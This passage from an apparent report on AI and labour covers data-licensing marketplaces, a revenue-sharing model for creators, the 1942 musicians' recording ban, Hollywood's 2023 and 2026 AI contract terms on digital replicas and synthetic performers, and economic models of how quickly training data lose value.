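Data buyers mostly reduce the risk of a bad purchase by checking work before they pay for it. On Chinese annotation platforms, according to Yang, workers are often paid only after a person or software has checked their work against a standard. Kled runs 14 checks on every upload, and buyers who have signed a contract can audit the datasets they license (Kled's *Trust Center*). This shifts the risk to sellers, who hand over their work before they learn whether it will be accepted.

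Sellers get much less information in return. On the same page, Kled says it has disclosed no buyers and promises never to name one without a court order. Someone who uploads videos of herself repairing bicycles cannot find out whether the buyer is a university or a company building a repair robot, and doesn't know what it paid.

Kled tells contributors that their identity hardly matters. Kled's *Why licensed data is becoming the future of AI training* gives the example of a clear, well-labelled ten-second video of a tree, which is worth the same whether the person who shot it has one follower or a billion. Kled presents this as good news for people without an audience, but it also means that anyone who can film a similar clip can replace the seller. In its upload handbook, Kled advises contributors to label their clips because AI companies pay more for labelled data, but it gives no prices.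 It ranks teaching and explaining, the material closest to work data, fourth among the five most useful kinds of upload, behind conversations, emotional moments and daily routines.

Neither side knows what the data will be good for later. Claru's terms cover any format "now known or later developed". The worker in the earlier example, who sold her recording for $232,000, ended up $68,000 short of covering her losses when a better training method arrived in the fifth year. A five-year licence would have covered them in full. She could have charged about $130,000 at the start and, once both sides knew about the better method, about $216,000 for the next five years. Together these payments are worth about $300,000 at the time of the first sale.

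The second payment depends on whether the buyer must stop using something when the licence runs out. If it can delete her recording and keep the trained model, she has little left to sell at renewal. The same is true for authors who agreed to three-year licences through HarperCollins. Courts disagree about whether a model contains the works used to train it. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics, which the court treated as copying. The same month, the High Court in London ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model did not store them.

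A contract can require the buyer to retire or retrain the model, which is expensive but possible. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the face recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent.

### Sharing the revenue

A recurring payment avoids most of this guesswork, since the seller earns more whenever the data turn out to be worth more. It also changes what the buyer wants from the seller. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a model of an online marketplace. Its revenue-sharing rule is inspired by a fund through which the stock photo company Shutterstock pays contributors.

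Two photographers, one better than the other, sell through the marketplace, which also sells AI images. Customers differ in taste and value a photo less the further it is from what they want. An AI image can match any customer's taste exactly, and its quality rises with the number and quality of the photographers whose work trained it. The marketplace sets one price for all photos and another for AI images. Each photographer gets a fixed share of her own sales and pays a fixed cost to stay. If she leaves, the marketplace loses both her photos and her training data.

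In the first case, the marketplace pays nothing for training data and requires photographers to supply it if they want to sell. It needs both photographers because an AI trained on only one photographer's work is worse and harder for customers to steer. The weaker photographer will leave unless her sales cover her costs, so the marketplace keeps photos cheap enough for her to sell what she needs to break even. Her option to leave therefore protects her sales but earns her no profit.

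If the marketplace has to share AI revenue with photographers who contribute data, the weaker photographer's share covers her costs even if she never sells another photo. The marketplace no longer has a reason to protect her sales, so it raises the price of photos, and customers move to AI images.

The table applies one of the paper's examples to a market of 1,000 customers. A perfectly matched photo is worth $70 to a customer if it comes from the stronger photographer and $40 if it comes from the weaker one. Photographers get 30 percent of revenue. Incomes and profits are rounded to the nearest $100.

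| | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, revenue shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a photo | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI image | none sold | $55 | $55 |
| Photos sold by the weaker photographer | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Photos sold by the stronger photographer | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI images sold | 0 | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker photographer's income after costs | $500 | $0 | $7,100 |
| Stronger photographer's income after costs | $2,600 | $2,800 | $8,100 |
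| Marketplace's profit | $10,600 | $42,900 | $38,900 |
| Customers' gain after paying | $9,800 | $6,200 | $300 |

Both photographers do much better with the revenue share, even though one of them no longer has any customers. The AI images are equally good and cost the same under both rules, so they displace more photo sales with revenue sharing only because photos cost more. Sharing revenue costs customers $5,900 and the marketplace $4,000, but the photographers together gain $12,400. The total rises by $2,500 because more customers get an image that matches their taste exactly. The marketplace would not choose to share revenue in this example, though Luo and colleagues find that it might if photographers had higher costs and so needed more sales to stay.

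Better AI widens the difference. If the marketplace doesn't pay for data, it charges more for AI images and leaves the photographers' prices and sales unchanged. If it shares revenue, it also raises the price of photos, until all customers buy AI images. In the example, this happens once the AI's own abilities add $15 to the value of each image. Each photographer then receives $10,500 for her data, before costs, and sells no photos.

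Luo and colleagues also test how much the result depends on their assumptions. If customers need a lot of effort to get what they want from the AI, the weaker photographer can win back some sales. An equal split keeps her participating even when her data add little to the AI, if the gap in quality between the photographers is large enough. If the marketplace pays each photographer according to what her data contribute, a displaced photographer whose data contribute little may drop out.

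The argument depends on the assumption that photographers who leave the marketplace take their data with them. Luo and colleagues justify it with cases such as an expiring licence, or an AI system that needs a steady flow of new photos. The assumption fails if photographers sell their data once on Neon's or Claru's terms. If the marketplace in the example already held permanent rights to both archives, it would not need the photographers to stay. After paying the photographer 30 percent, it could keep at most $49 from a $70 photo, but it could keep all $55 from an AI image. It would therefore price photos too high for anyone to buy, sell AI images to all 1,000 customers and keep the $55,000. Both photographers would lose every sale, as the weaker one does with shared revenue, but neither would receive any further payment.

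A photographer's pay for her data would then depend entirely on the original sale price. If each round of the example is a year and interest is 5 percent, $4,000 would replace the weaker photographer's pre-AI income for ten years. The revenue share over the same period is worth about $55,000. If she asked only for the income she stood to lose, she would give up more than nine-tenths of what her data could earn her.

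The model has only two photographers, though, and the AI is worthless to the marketplace without them. Real marketplaces have thousands of contributors, and losing one archive makes almost no difference. If 100 photographers split the same 30 percent of AI revenue, each would get about $150, less than the weaker photographer's costs of about $500. She would leave, and the marketplace would have little reason to stop her.

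## What strikes and union contracts have secured since 2023

A marketplace with a hundred photographers can do without any one of them, but it would struggle if all hundred left at once. Strikers rely on the same fact, though they intend to return. They stop work together, and the employer loses money until the two sides settle. Both sides can estimate that loss beforehand, so the threat of a strike also affects negotiations in which nobody walks out.

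An employer with a usable copy of the strikers' work loses less during a strike, while the strikers lose as much as before. Suppose a studio's filming brings in $10 million a week after all costs except the performers' pay, which is $4 million, leaving the studio $6 million. If the performers walk out and filming stops, the studio loses $6 million a week and the performers lose $4 million. If the studio has digital copies of its performers that can finish half the scenes at almost no cost, it takes in $5 million a week during the strike and pays no performers. It is then only $1 million a week worse off, while the performers still lose $4 million. If the copies can finish 60 percent of the scenes, the studio loses nothing, so copies can break a strike even when they are much less capable than the performers.

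### The musicians who stopped making records

American musicians faced a version of this problem in 1942. Radio stations could play records that musicians had made instead of hiring musicians to perform. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, argued that musicians, unlike the iceman replaced by the refrigerator, had made the thing that replaced them. He wanted record companies to pay royalties. From 1 August, the union barred its members from recording for commercial companies, though they could still play at concerts and on live radio.

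RCA Victor, Columbia and Decca had prepared by spending July recording their most popular artists, and they sold that stock for months. When it ran low they reissued old records, some from as far back as 1925. One was a 1939 song by Harry James's band that had sold about 5,000 copies. Its singer, Frank Sinatra, had since become famous, so Columbia put his name in large type and the record reached number two. The ban didn't stop singers from recording, so companies also backed them with vocal groups instead of orchestras. Sinatra recorded nine songs this way, and seven charted.

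But the stock held only songs that musicians had already recorded, and it eventually ran out. Decca settled in September 1943, agreeing to pay into a relief fund that the union controlled, and Capitol settled in October. RCA Victor and Columbia held out for another year while their competitors sold new records. The union defied the National War Labor Board and rejected a personal appeal from President Roosevelt. RCA Victor and Columbia gave in on 11 November 1944, 27 months after the ban began, on much the same terms as the others.

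The royalties went to the fund rather than to the players on a particular record, which was sensible because a musician could lose a radio job to a record she had never played on. The union spent the money on free public concerts that gave musicians work. In 1947 Congress outlawed union-run funds of this kind. Musicians stopped recording again for most of 1948, and the settlement put the royalties under an independent trustee.

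The fund didn't save the big bands. Americans bought 127 million records in 1941 and 400 million in 1947, but by then the singers were the stars and the bands were in decline. The recording ban hastened this by keeping instrumentalists out of the studio while singers went on recording. The military draft, fuel rationing and a shortage of shellac for records also hurt the bands, so it is hard to say how much the ban mattered. The episode shows that workers can win a recurring payment for recordings of their work and still lose their jobs.

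### The studio's first draft

By 2023 Hollywood's writers and actors faced software that, unlike a stockpile of records, could produce new work. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) negotiates a single contract for film and television writers with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the big studios and streaming services. That spring the Guild asked the companies not to use AI to write or rewrite scripts, not to use AI text as source material, and not to train AI on work covered by the contract. According to the WGA, the studios rejected all three requests and offered annual meetings about advances in technology. Global News' *Hollywood strikes* reports that the Guild's 11,500 members walked out on 2 May over pay, streaming and AI.

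By August the studios were offering raises totaling 13 percent over three years and a promise that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script (ABC News, 2023). The Guild rejected the offer. Writers returned to work on 27 September, after 148 days on strike.

The new WGA contract stops studios from using chatbot drafts to cut a writer's fee. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for a first draft and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without this rule, it could have a chatbot produce a poor first draft and then hire a writer to fix it for $40,000. Under the contract, the studio has to treat her as the script's first writer and pay her the full $100,000, according to WGA's *Know Your Rights*. Even if chatbots improve, the studio can't use them to lower her fee for that script.

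Companies must also tell writers when material they give them contains AI-generated text. Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require it. These clauses don't require studios to buy as many scripts as before. Henerson (2026), writing in the Guild's magazine, recalls that studios were already looking for ways to give more work to fewer writers.

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) didn't get the ban on AI training it wanted. Because the law was unsettled, each side reserved its rights, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*. The WGA can still argue that training AI on its members' scripts is illegal, and the companies can still argue that it isn't. Companies must also meet the WGA at least twice a year, if it asks, to discuss how they use AI. Before the five-month strike, they had offered annual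 meetings. Carpenter's *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers' new WGA contract* reports that Susan Schurman, a labour scholar at Rutgers University, thought the contract prevented companies from using writers to train AI, but that overstates what the WGA won.

The Guild asked for raises of 6, 5 and 5 percent, the studios offered 4, 3 and 2, and they settled on 5, 4 and 3.5.

### The disputed scan

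SAG-AFTRA, a union of about 160,000 actors, broadcasters and other performers, struck the same companies for 118 days, from 14 July to 9 November 2023. On the day the union announced the strike, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, accused the studios of proposing to scan background actors (extras), give them "one day's pay" and use their likeness "for the rest of eternity" without asking or paying them again, Gizmodo reported.

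The studios denied the claim the same day. In AMPTP's *Statement From Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding False Claim* (2023), they wrote that their proposal let a company use a background actor's digital replica only in the film for which it had hired her. Any other use would require her consent and a negotiated fee, subject to a minimum. They repeated this in AMPTP's *Statement from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* and said they agreed with the union that making a new performance from someone's likeness requires consent and payment.

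The union's own accounts differ on the pay, which was one day's in the announcement and half a day's in SAG-AFTRA's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023), published four days later. That document is written as an imaginary exchange between "us" and "them", so it paraphrases the studios' position. The studios' denials are also paraphrases, so neither establishes what they proposed.

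There is some evidence that producers did want broad permission. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Background Basics* (2024) answers a question from background actors whose vouchers, the forms they sign for a day's work, let the producer use their "simulated likeness and voice". It tells them that the new contract overrides such wording. One question in a leaflet is little evidence of how common such vouchers were, and it doesn't prove that the studios made the same demand in the talks. The union also accused the studios of wanting to train AI on performances without consent or payment, and neither of the studios' statements addresses that.

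### Paying for a replica by the day

SAG-AFTRA members ratified the actors' contract on 5 December 2023, with 78 percent in favour. The contract defines a digital replica as a copy of a performer's voice or likeness made with digital technology. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a producer who wants to scan an actor has to give her at least 48 hours' notice and describe the intended use in reasonable detail. The producer can't hide the request in the standard terms, and the actor has to sign or initial it separately. Time spent on the scan counts as work.

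An actor can't consent in advance to every future use of her digital replica. The producer must get her consent again before using it in another project, except within a named series of films such as a trilogy. If she has died, the producer needs consent from her estate or the union.

| Whose replica | Minimum pay in the film she was hired for | Minimum pay in another film |
|---|---|---|
| Principal actor | Her own daily rate, or the union's if higher, for each day she would have worked | A fee she negotiates, starting at the union's day rate |
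| Background actor | Pay for the day of the scan, or a principal's pay if the replica plays a principal role | A fee she negotiates, starting at the background day rate |
| Actor who did no work for the film | Not applicable | A fee she negotiates, with no minimum until 2026 |

If an actor earns $2,000 a day and her replica appears in scenes that would have taken her three days, the producer owes her $6,000, plus any residuals she would have earned in person. The producer may save on crew and locations, but not on her pay. The exceptions are mainly for people whose pay already covers the extra days. A guest star who works three days on an hour-long episode, and whose replica does the equivalent of three more, gets nothing extra if her fee would have covered all six.

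The employer owns the scan but can't use it without consent and, in most cases, further payment. Ownership therefore matters much less under these contracts than under a data marketplace's perpetual licence, where the uploader gives up the right to both.

Individual consent alone would be weak protection for background actors, because a studio can easily replace one who refuses, whereas a studio that wants a particular star's face has to deal with her. Under the union's contract, producers must therefore hire a set number of human background actors each day before they can fill a scene any other way, and replicas don't count towards that number. In 2023 the union raised the number on the West Coast to match the East, which it expected to create 10,700 more days of background work a year (SAG-AFTRA, 2023).

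The contract also covered synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that look like real people but copy no one in particular. Producers who used one in place of a human had to notify the union and bargain over payment, "if any". If they didn't, the contract let the union seek damages in arbitration but not stop the film, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence Terms of SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract* (2023).

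### Payments that continue

Long before AI, Hollywood's unions had a model for recurring payment in residuals, which companies pay to writers and performers when they show or sell finished work again. In 1960 film actors went on strike for residuals on films shown on television. They won them for new films but gave up their claim on older ones in return for a lump sum, which started their pension and health plan. The older films kept earning money on television for decades, but their actors received no further payment.

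The value of a residual depends on what the seller knows about use. Streaming services kept their viewing figures secret, so writers couldn't tell whether a show was a hit. Since 2023, the services have had to give the Guild the total hours that people stream their own high-budget shows. They also pay a bonus if a show's viewing is equivalent to a fifth of the service's US subscribers watching it. On the largest services, the writers' bonus came to $16,415 for an hour-long episode. The actors' bonus equals their ordinary streaming residual, with three-quarters going to the show's cast and a quarter to a fund for other performers, much as the musicians shared their royalties.

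Writers raised their bonus by half in 2026, and the ordinary three-year residual on an hour-long episode for Netflix, Amazon or Disney will rise from $87,546 to $93,895 by the end of the contract, according to the WGA. But these formulas pay writers only when their episodes are shown, so a company that trains an AI model on an episode owes the writer nothing under them, however much money it makes from the model.

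### Games and commercials

Video-game performers went on strike on 26 July 2024, mainly over AI. Game makers often record an actor's voice or movements and reuse them in the game, so replicas fit easily into their existing process. During the strike, SAG-AFTRA let members work for any developer that accepted its AI terms, and after nine months it said it had signed more than 195 games this way. The union hoped these deals would put pressure on the big publishers, as Decca and Capitol had put pressure on their larger competitors by settling early in 1943. But most of the games were independent titles, which compete less with the big publishers than Decca's new records did with Columbia's.

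The union suspended the strike in June 2025, after almost eleven months, and members ratified the contract in July. Game companies now have to get performers' consent for replicas and disclose how they use them. Performers can suspend that consent during a strike, which stops companies from making new material with their replicas.

The advertising industry settled without a strike in April 2025. Advertisers can't train AI on performers' data without consent. When an advertiser uses a replica in place of an in-person performance, the actor gets 1.5 times the fee for a recording session, plus the usual payments for as long as the commercial runs. The advertiser can count one session fee towards those later payments, according to *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs transform in the digital age* (2025) by DLA Piper, the law firm that negotiated for the advertisers. Even so, the replica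 costs more than the session it replaces, so an advertiser needs a reason to use it other than saving on the actor's pay.

Consent rules are looser for commercials than for film. An advertiser can get consent in advance for commercials it hasn't yet planned, as long as they are for the same product line and production starts within the original commercial's permitted period of use, which is now up to 24 months.

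If a commercial includes at least one human in a main on-camera role, the advertiser owes 1.5 session fees for each synthetic performer, plus pension and health contributions. If every performer is synthetic, there is no fixed price, and the two sides have to negotiate a contribution, "if any". An advertiser might therefore pay less to replace the whole cast than to replace half of it, so all-synthetic commercials are an obvious way to save money. Perhaps the negotiators thought commercials without any people were too rare to need a set price.

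### What writers and actors got in 2026

Neither the writers nor the actors struck in 2026. Writers approved a four-year contract in April, and actors approved theirs on 4 June after what Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, called "drama-free negotiations". According to Fuster (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, 91 percent of the actors who voted approved the contract, but only 19 percent of members voted. Turnout was 38 percent in 2023.

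Writers kept their 2023 terms and gained a new one on AI training. A company that licenses their scripts, or films made from them, to train a commercial AI system now has to tell the Guild in writing. The Guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the company doesn't have to pay or agree to anything. The Guild will at least learn which studios are selling this material, which should help it set a price in its next contract or bring the legal claim it reserved in 2023.

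The actors' version has gaps that a studio could use. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), it requires disclosure only if the studio licenses performances for payment to an unaffiliated company that is training a publicly available generative AI system. A studio that trains its own system on its own films has no duty under this clause to tell anyone.

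Actors did much better on replicas. The most important change for bargaining is that producers can't use a performer's replica during a strike if the use needs her consent and she could refuse to work. In the example of the studio and its digital copies, the replicas then contribute nothing, and the studio once again loses $6 million a week, as long as it obeys the rule.

The ban could be difficult to enforce. When its 2020 contracts ended in 2023, SAG-AFTRA lost the right to take new disputes under them to arbitration, as it warned members at the time. The 2026 contract expires on 30 June 2030, and a strike would most likely begin after that. Unless the two sides have agreed that the ban and its enforcement continue after the contract expires, the union might have to go to court or the labour board during a strike.

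A second rule makes it harder for producers to prepare for a walkout by scanning every performer in advance, the way record companies stockpiled recordings in July 1942. Producers now need an "articulable business reason", meaning one they can put into words, before they ask to scan a performer. They don't have to volunteer the reason when they hire her, so the rule will mainly help performers who know to ask.

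Several other changes close gaps in the 2023 rules:

- The replica rules now apply when a producer builds the replica from ordinary footage, without a scan.
- An actor who owns a ready-made replica must get at least the union's day rate for its use, plus residuals. Otherwise, actors with replicas to rent could have undercut those who turned up in person.
- A producer who sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the same duties in writing. Sellers on the data marketplaces have no such protection against resale.
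- For films that start shooting from July 2027, producers need the actor's consent before they use her replica to dub her performance into another language.

The dubbing rule gives the choice to the actor on screen. The Spanish or German voice actor who would have dubbed her loses the work but has no say. A worker who sells her recording weakens her colleagues in the same way, but here the colleagues live in another country and usually belong to another union.

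### The fee that actors didn't get

An actor has some leverage when a producer wants a digital replica of her because she can refuse, but no individual can refuse on behalf of a synthetic performer that isn't modeled on anyone in particular. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. Under the "Tilly Tax", an idea named after her, a producer who used a synthetic performer would pay a union fund what a human would have earned.

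TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that people in the industry expected the union to propose the fee, and that two anonymous studio sources called it a nonstarter because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for the studios. Since both sources came from the studios' side, it is unclear how hard the union pushed. The union did not win the fee, which is absent from the talent agents' summary of the contract.

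Producers agreed that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule. If the talks fail, the union can take the producer to arbitration, and the damages can exceed what a human would have earned. The producer must also show that the synthetic adds value compared with a replica of a real actor. This may be the strongest part of the test because, as Crabtree-Ireland pointed out, replicas and synthetics can do nearly the same things, so it is hard to justify using a synthetic, for which no actor is paid.

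The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland thinks the uncertainty will itself deter studios, and he expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, a long time for a production with a crew on hire.

Whether he is right depends largely on how much arbitrators award. If a human would cost $50,000 for a role and a synthetic $5,000, a fee equal to the human's pay would raise the synthetic's cost to $55,000, leaving the studio no financial reason to use it. Under the value test, the studio saves $45,000 if nobody objects or if it wins in arbitration. If it expects an even chance of losing and damages of $50,000, the synthetic still leaves it $20,000 ahead on average. With damages of $150,000, it would be $30,000 behind. A studio that can't guess the figure may well avoid synthetics for now, but after one or two low awards, every other studio would know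 the risk. The contract has been in force only since July 2026.

The advertisers had accepted a fixed charge a year earlier, so the idea was workable. But an advertiser needs a few performers for a day or two, and the cost is small compared with what it spends on airtime. A studio that agreed to such a charge could be paying it for entire casts.

### How far Hollywood's example goes

The writers' and actors' unions had unusual advantages. Few US workers have a union, but writers and actors bargain with nearly all the big film and television employers at once, so a studio in a dispute can't easily hire the same people through a competitor. Their members already had residuals and union minimums, so paying for a digital replica by the day required few new payment arrangements.

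The strikes' timing may have mattered more. In 2023 a studio without writers or actors had to stop. *The Last of Us*, *Stranger Things* and *Abbott Elementary* all paused, and no AI system could have finished them. The strikes therefore show what workers can win over AI while their labour is still hard to replace, as the bargaining model would predict, but they are poor evidence of what a union could win once AI can copy that labour well. In 2026 the studios could still describe synthetic performers as hypothetical, so they gave up very little by promising to limit them.

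The actors' next real test comes in 2030, because their 2026 contract runs for four years instead of Hollywood's usual three. The studios proposed the extra year to make the industry more stable, and the union says it agreed only when they made it worthwhile (SAG-AFTRA, 2026, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*). If AI video keeps improving, the extra year also gives the studios more time to build systems that could weaken the next strike. The actors' television animation contracts, which members ratified in October, also run for four years (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

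The unions also bargained while the industry was shrinking, which limited what they could ask for. The WGA attributes part of the strain on its health fund to the loss of writing jobs as the industry contracted. In 2026 it made the fund a priority, and the companies agreed to put in $280 million of new money over four years. Most minimum pay rates rose by only 1.5 percent in the first year. A clause about notice of training licences cost the companies little by comparison. None of the AI clauses guarantee a writer a job when a studio makes fewer shows.

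### Employers who won't discuss it

Other unions have had trouble getting AI onto the agenda. In British Columbia, employers of longshore workers, health-care workers and teachers have all resisted AI clauses, according to *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026). A union representing 1,800 staff at the British Columbia Institute of Technology asked for AI to count as technological change under its contract, for a joint committee, and for a human to review any hiring or disciplinary decision made by AI. The institute refused all three. Its vice-president, Chris Hudson, argued that AI changes too quickly for the two sides to agree on wording. The union was unconvinced, but AI wasn't its top priority, so it dropped the proposals and ratified a contract in May.

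Film crews in the same province disprove the strongest form of Hudson's argument. About 10,000 of them belong to a union local whose contract defines AI terms, requires employers to consult the union before they introduce an AI tool, and protects workers from blame if a tool they were told to use breaks copyright law. Some of the wording dates from 2023, and Crystal Braunwarth, who represents the local, says it still holds up but needs revising. Hudson is right that such language ages, but the two sides can reasonably update it when they renegotiate the contract every few years.

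In Ontario, the public-sector unions OPSEU and CUPE have also brought AI language into their contract talks, and an arbitration ruling there has shown how firmly employers resist it, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). Some unions outside film have won protections. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November by the Economic Policy Institute and the technology arm of the US union federation AFL-CIO, lists limits on surveillance and protections against job displacement among the gains. It also calls on Congress to pass the PRO Act, a bill that would strengthen the right to bargain.

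Workers also need an event to strike over, and some employers may never provide one. Local 34-UNITE HERE, a union of 3,933 clerical and technical workers at Yale University, describes what it calls passive automation, in which AI takes over tasks and the university doesn't replace people who quit or retire. In *Artificial University*, the union accuses Yale of breaking a legal duty to involve workers in its introduction of AI. This is the union's side of the dispute, but if its description is accurate, Yale can shrink its staff without firing or scanning anyone, and a walkout would stop a little less of the university's work after each departure.

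## How long buyers need workers after the sale

If the union's account is right, Yale can leave a retired clerk's desk empty for as long as its software does her work well enough. Anyone who buys a recording of a worker's skill likewise needs it to stay useful. Claru's terms let it use an uploaded video forever, but that right is of little use once the job in the video has changed. A single sale can end a worker's bargaining power only if the recording stays useful for about as long as the worker would have kept working.

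### Recordings that go out of date

A recording of a payroll specialist setting up child-support deductions goes out of date when the legal limit changes or the software vendor redesigns its screens.

Cai (2026), in *The AI Skill Trap*, includes this kind of ageing in a model of AI at work. In the model, the best way to do a job drifts a little every year, so old records gradually stop describing it. Cai set the speed of the drift to match how US wages rise with experience, which is only an indirect guide to how fast data age. At that speed, an archive that receives no new records loses about 10.5 percent of its usefulness each year, measured by how much it reduces errors, and half in a little more than six years.

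In the earlier example, a worker lost $30,000 a year because the system trained on her recording could produce $60,000 a year without her. If the system's output fell by 10.5 percent a year, her loss would fall at the same rate, and about $154,000 would cover ten years of losses instead of $232,000. She would still lose $11,000 in the tenth year.

A firm is unlikely to let a useful system become outdated like this. Anyone who does payroll under the new rules can supply fresh records, often just by correcting the system's mistakes. Ageing data therefore give the original specialist leverage only if she learns the new rules before her colleagues do, or if the firm has already dismissed them.

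Firms also need people for the cases a system gets wrong. *Managing the Human Fallback* distinguishes the quality of a system's work when it functions from how often it functions. Waymo's driverless cars, for example, crash less often than human drivers but still call a remote specialist when the road ahead is confusing.

Suppose a worker produces $100,000 of value a year, and a system can do her job but fails on a tenth of the work. Keeping her on call adds $10,000 a year, so she would earn $5,000 if she and the firm split that evenly. She could cover ten such systems and earn $50,000, as she did before, as long as they didn't all fail at once, but the firm would no longer need nine of her colleagues. If the failure rate fell to 1 percent, one person could cover a hundred systems. She would be worth more where failures do serious damage, as in driving.

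People on call also get less practice. One study cited in the paper found that after experienced doctors began using AI to help spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies, their detection rate without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. An employer may therefore have to pay to maintain its workers' skills. Shell already requires early-career staff to frame a problem themselves before they use AI. In the paper's model, a firm whose workers can't leave gives the most practice to the least skilled. If workers can leave, the firm may favour the most skilled, who choose employers partly by how much they will learn.

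### New tasks

A job that didn't exist last year has no archive of past work. Acemoglu and colleagues, who proposed intellectual property protection for expertise in a paper on pro-worker AI, sort technologies by how they affect the value of people's skills.

| Kind of technology | Example | Effect on the value of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers faster | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down, since electricians do more but prices may fall |
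| Makes machines better | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down, for the same reason |
| Automates tasks | A robot that installs cable | Down |
| Levels expertise | A fingertip sensor lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen without a lab test | Up for the newcomers, down for those who did the job before |
| Creates new tasks | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks, which need new skills to install | Up |

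They consider only the creation of new tasks unambiguously good for workers. Until someone records a new task, the firm again has nothing to fall back on, so the people who master it first can bargain as workers did before AI. The call-centre assistant is closer to the levelling technologies, since most of its benefit went to novices.

In 2018 more than six in ten US workers had specialties that did not exist in 1940. The title "data scientist" dates from 2008, and by 2024 the US had 246,000 data scientists earning a median of $113,000. But new jobs have often gone to people other than those who lost the old ones. After 1980, automation mostly displaced production and clerical workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree. New work also pays badly if almost anyone can do it. Amazon added more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and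 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, and automation now threatens many of them.

Acemoglu and colleagues think firms have too little incentive to create new tasks. They cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. A well-paid new task would be an obvious target once the firm had enough records of it, so a worker's advantage in that task would last only while data on it were scarce.

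### Data that never wear out

Farboodi and colleagues model an economy in which every unit of output, whether a person or a machine produces it, leaves behind data that can train AI to do the same task. The data never age, because the tasks stay the same and a system that has learned one can always do it. More data make AI more productive, with diminishing returns:

AI's productivity in a task = constant × (data on that task)^η

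η (eta), a number between 0 and 1, measures how much AI improves with more data. At η = 0.2, the value used in the paper's simulations, ten times as much data makes AI about 1.6 times as productive. Each task goes to a person or AI, whichever is cheaper.

The other important number, σ (sigma), measures how easily one task can replace another. A restaurant with excellent booking software still needs somebody to cook, so σ is low. A company that can reach its customers equally well by phone or email will move almost all contact to the cheaper one, so σ is high.

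The outcome depends on whether σ is larger than 1/η. Suppose η is 0.2, and AI already does both invoicing and debt collection, learns both equally easily, and has twice as much data on invoicing. The equations imply that invoicing then generates 2^(σ × η) times as much new data as debt collection. If σ is 0.5, invoicing generates only 1.07 times as much, which is less than the existing ratio of 2, so debt collection catches up. If σ is 5.5, invoicing generates 2.14 times as much and pulls further ahead. If σ is 5, which equals 1/η, invoicing generates exactly twice as much and the ratio stays the same.

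When σ is at or below 1/η, computing power keeps going to the tasks with the least data, and AI eventually does every task. When σ is above 1/η and AI learns some tasks much more easily than others, computing power concentrates on a few tasks, and people permanently keep some of the others.

In Farboodi and colleagues' model, workers do better at first when other tasks can't easily replace theirs, but worse in the long run. The economy needs the scarce human tasks, so people do a lot of them, and their work produces the data that AI lacked. Wages rise for a while and then level off, and capital owners get all further growth. If AI instead gets stuck on a few tasks, wages rise without limit. Level wages are still better than the zero in Cullen and colleagues' model. But Farboodi and colleagues assume competitive markets with no bargaining and no sale of data, so their result describes the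 demand for labour as a whole rather than one worker's leverage.

Full automation can take a very long time. Once the long-run pattern sets in, the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power law, in proportion to

1 / (time)^(η / (1 − η))

With η = 0.2 the exponent is a quarter, so each halving of the share takes sixteen times as much elapsed time. If people did 4 percent of tasks after ten years, they would still do 2 percent after 160 years. But this slow decline protects few jobs, because in the paper's simulation it begins when AI already does about 95 percent of tasks. The result also assumes a fixed stock of computers and other capital, which poorly describes an economy that is rapidly building data centres. In a simplified version where capital can grow, AI does every task within a finite time.

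A high σ doesn't protect workers either if data on one task help AI with others. When data from any task help AI with every other task, directly or through a chain of related tasks, AI ends up doing every task, whatever σ and η are.

All of these results change if data go out of date. Farboodi and colleagues don't work out this case, but their equations give a rough answer. If a tenth of the data expired every year, the archive for each task would stop growing at about ten years' worth of output. With a fixed amount of computing, AI's productivity in that task would level off too. Workers could then keep any task for which ten years of records weren't enough to make AI cheaper than a worker, at least until computing became cheaper.

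The researchers suggest in their conclusion that new tasks could also keep people in work. People need far fewer examples than AI to learn a task, so they have an advantage until their own work produces enough data for AI to catch up. If new tasks appear slowly, AI may learn them from data on older, similar tasks before people gain much of a lead. There is little such data when new tasks appear quickly, because the most similar tasks are also new.

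### When workers rely on the system

Data can also get worse because the people who produce it become less skilled. In Cai's model, AI learns from a shared archive of workers' past work, and each worker decides every year how much of her job to hand over to the AI. Handing work over improves her results immediately, especially if she is unskilled, but she then learns only a quarter as fast as she would by doing the work herself. Cai based that fraction on experiments with students and programmers who used AI.

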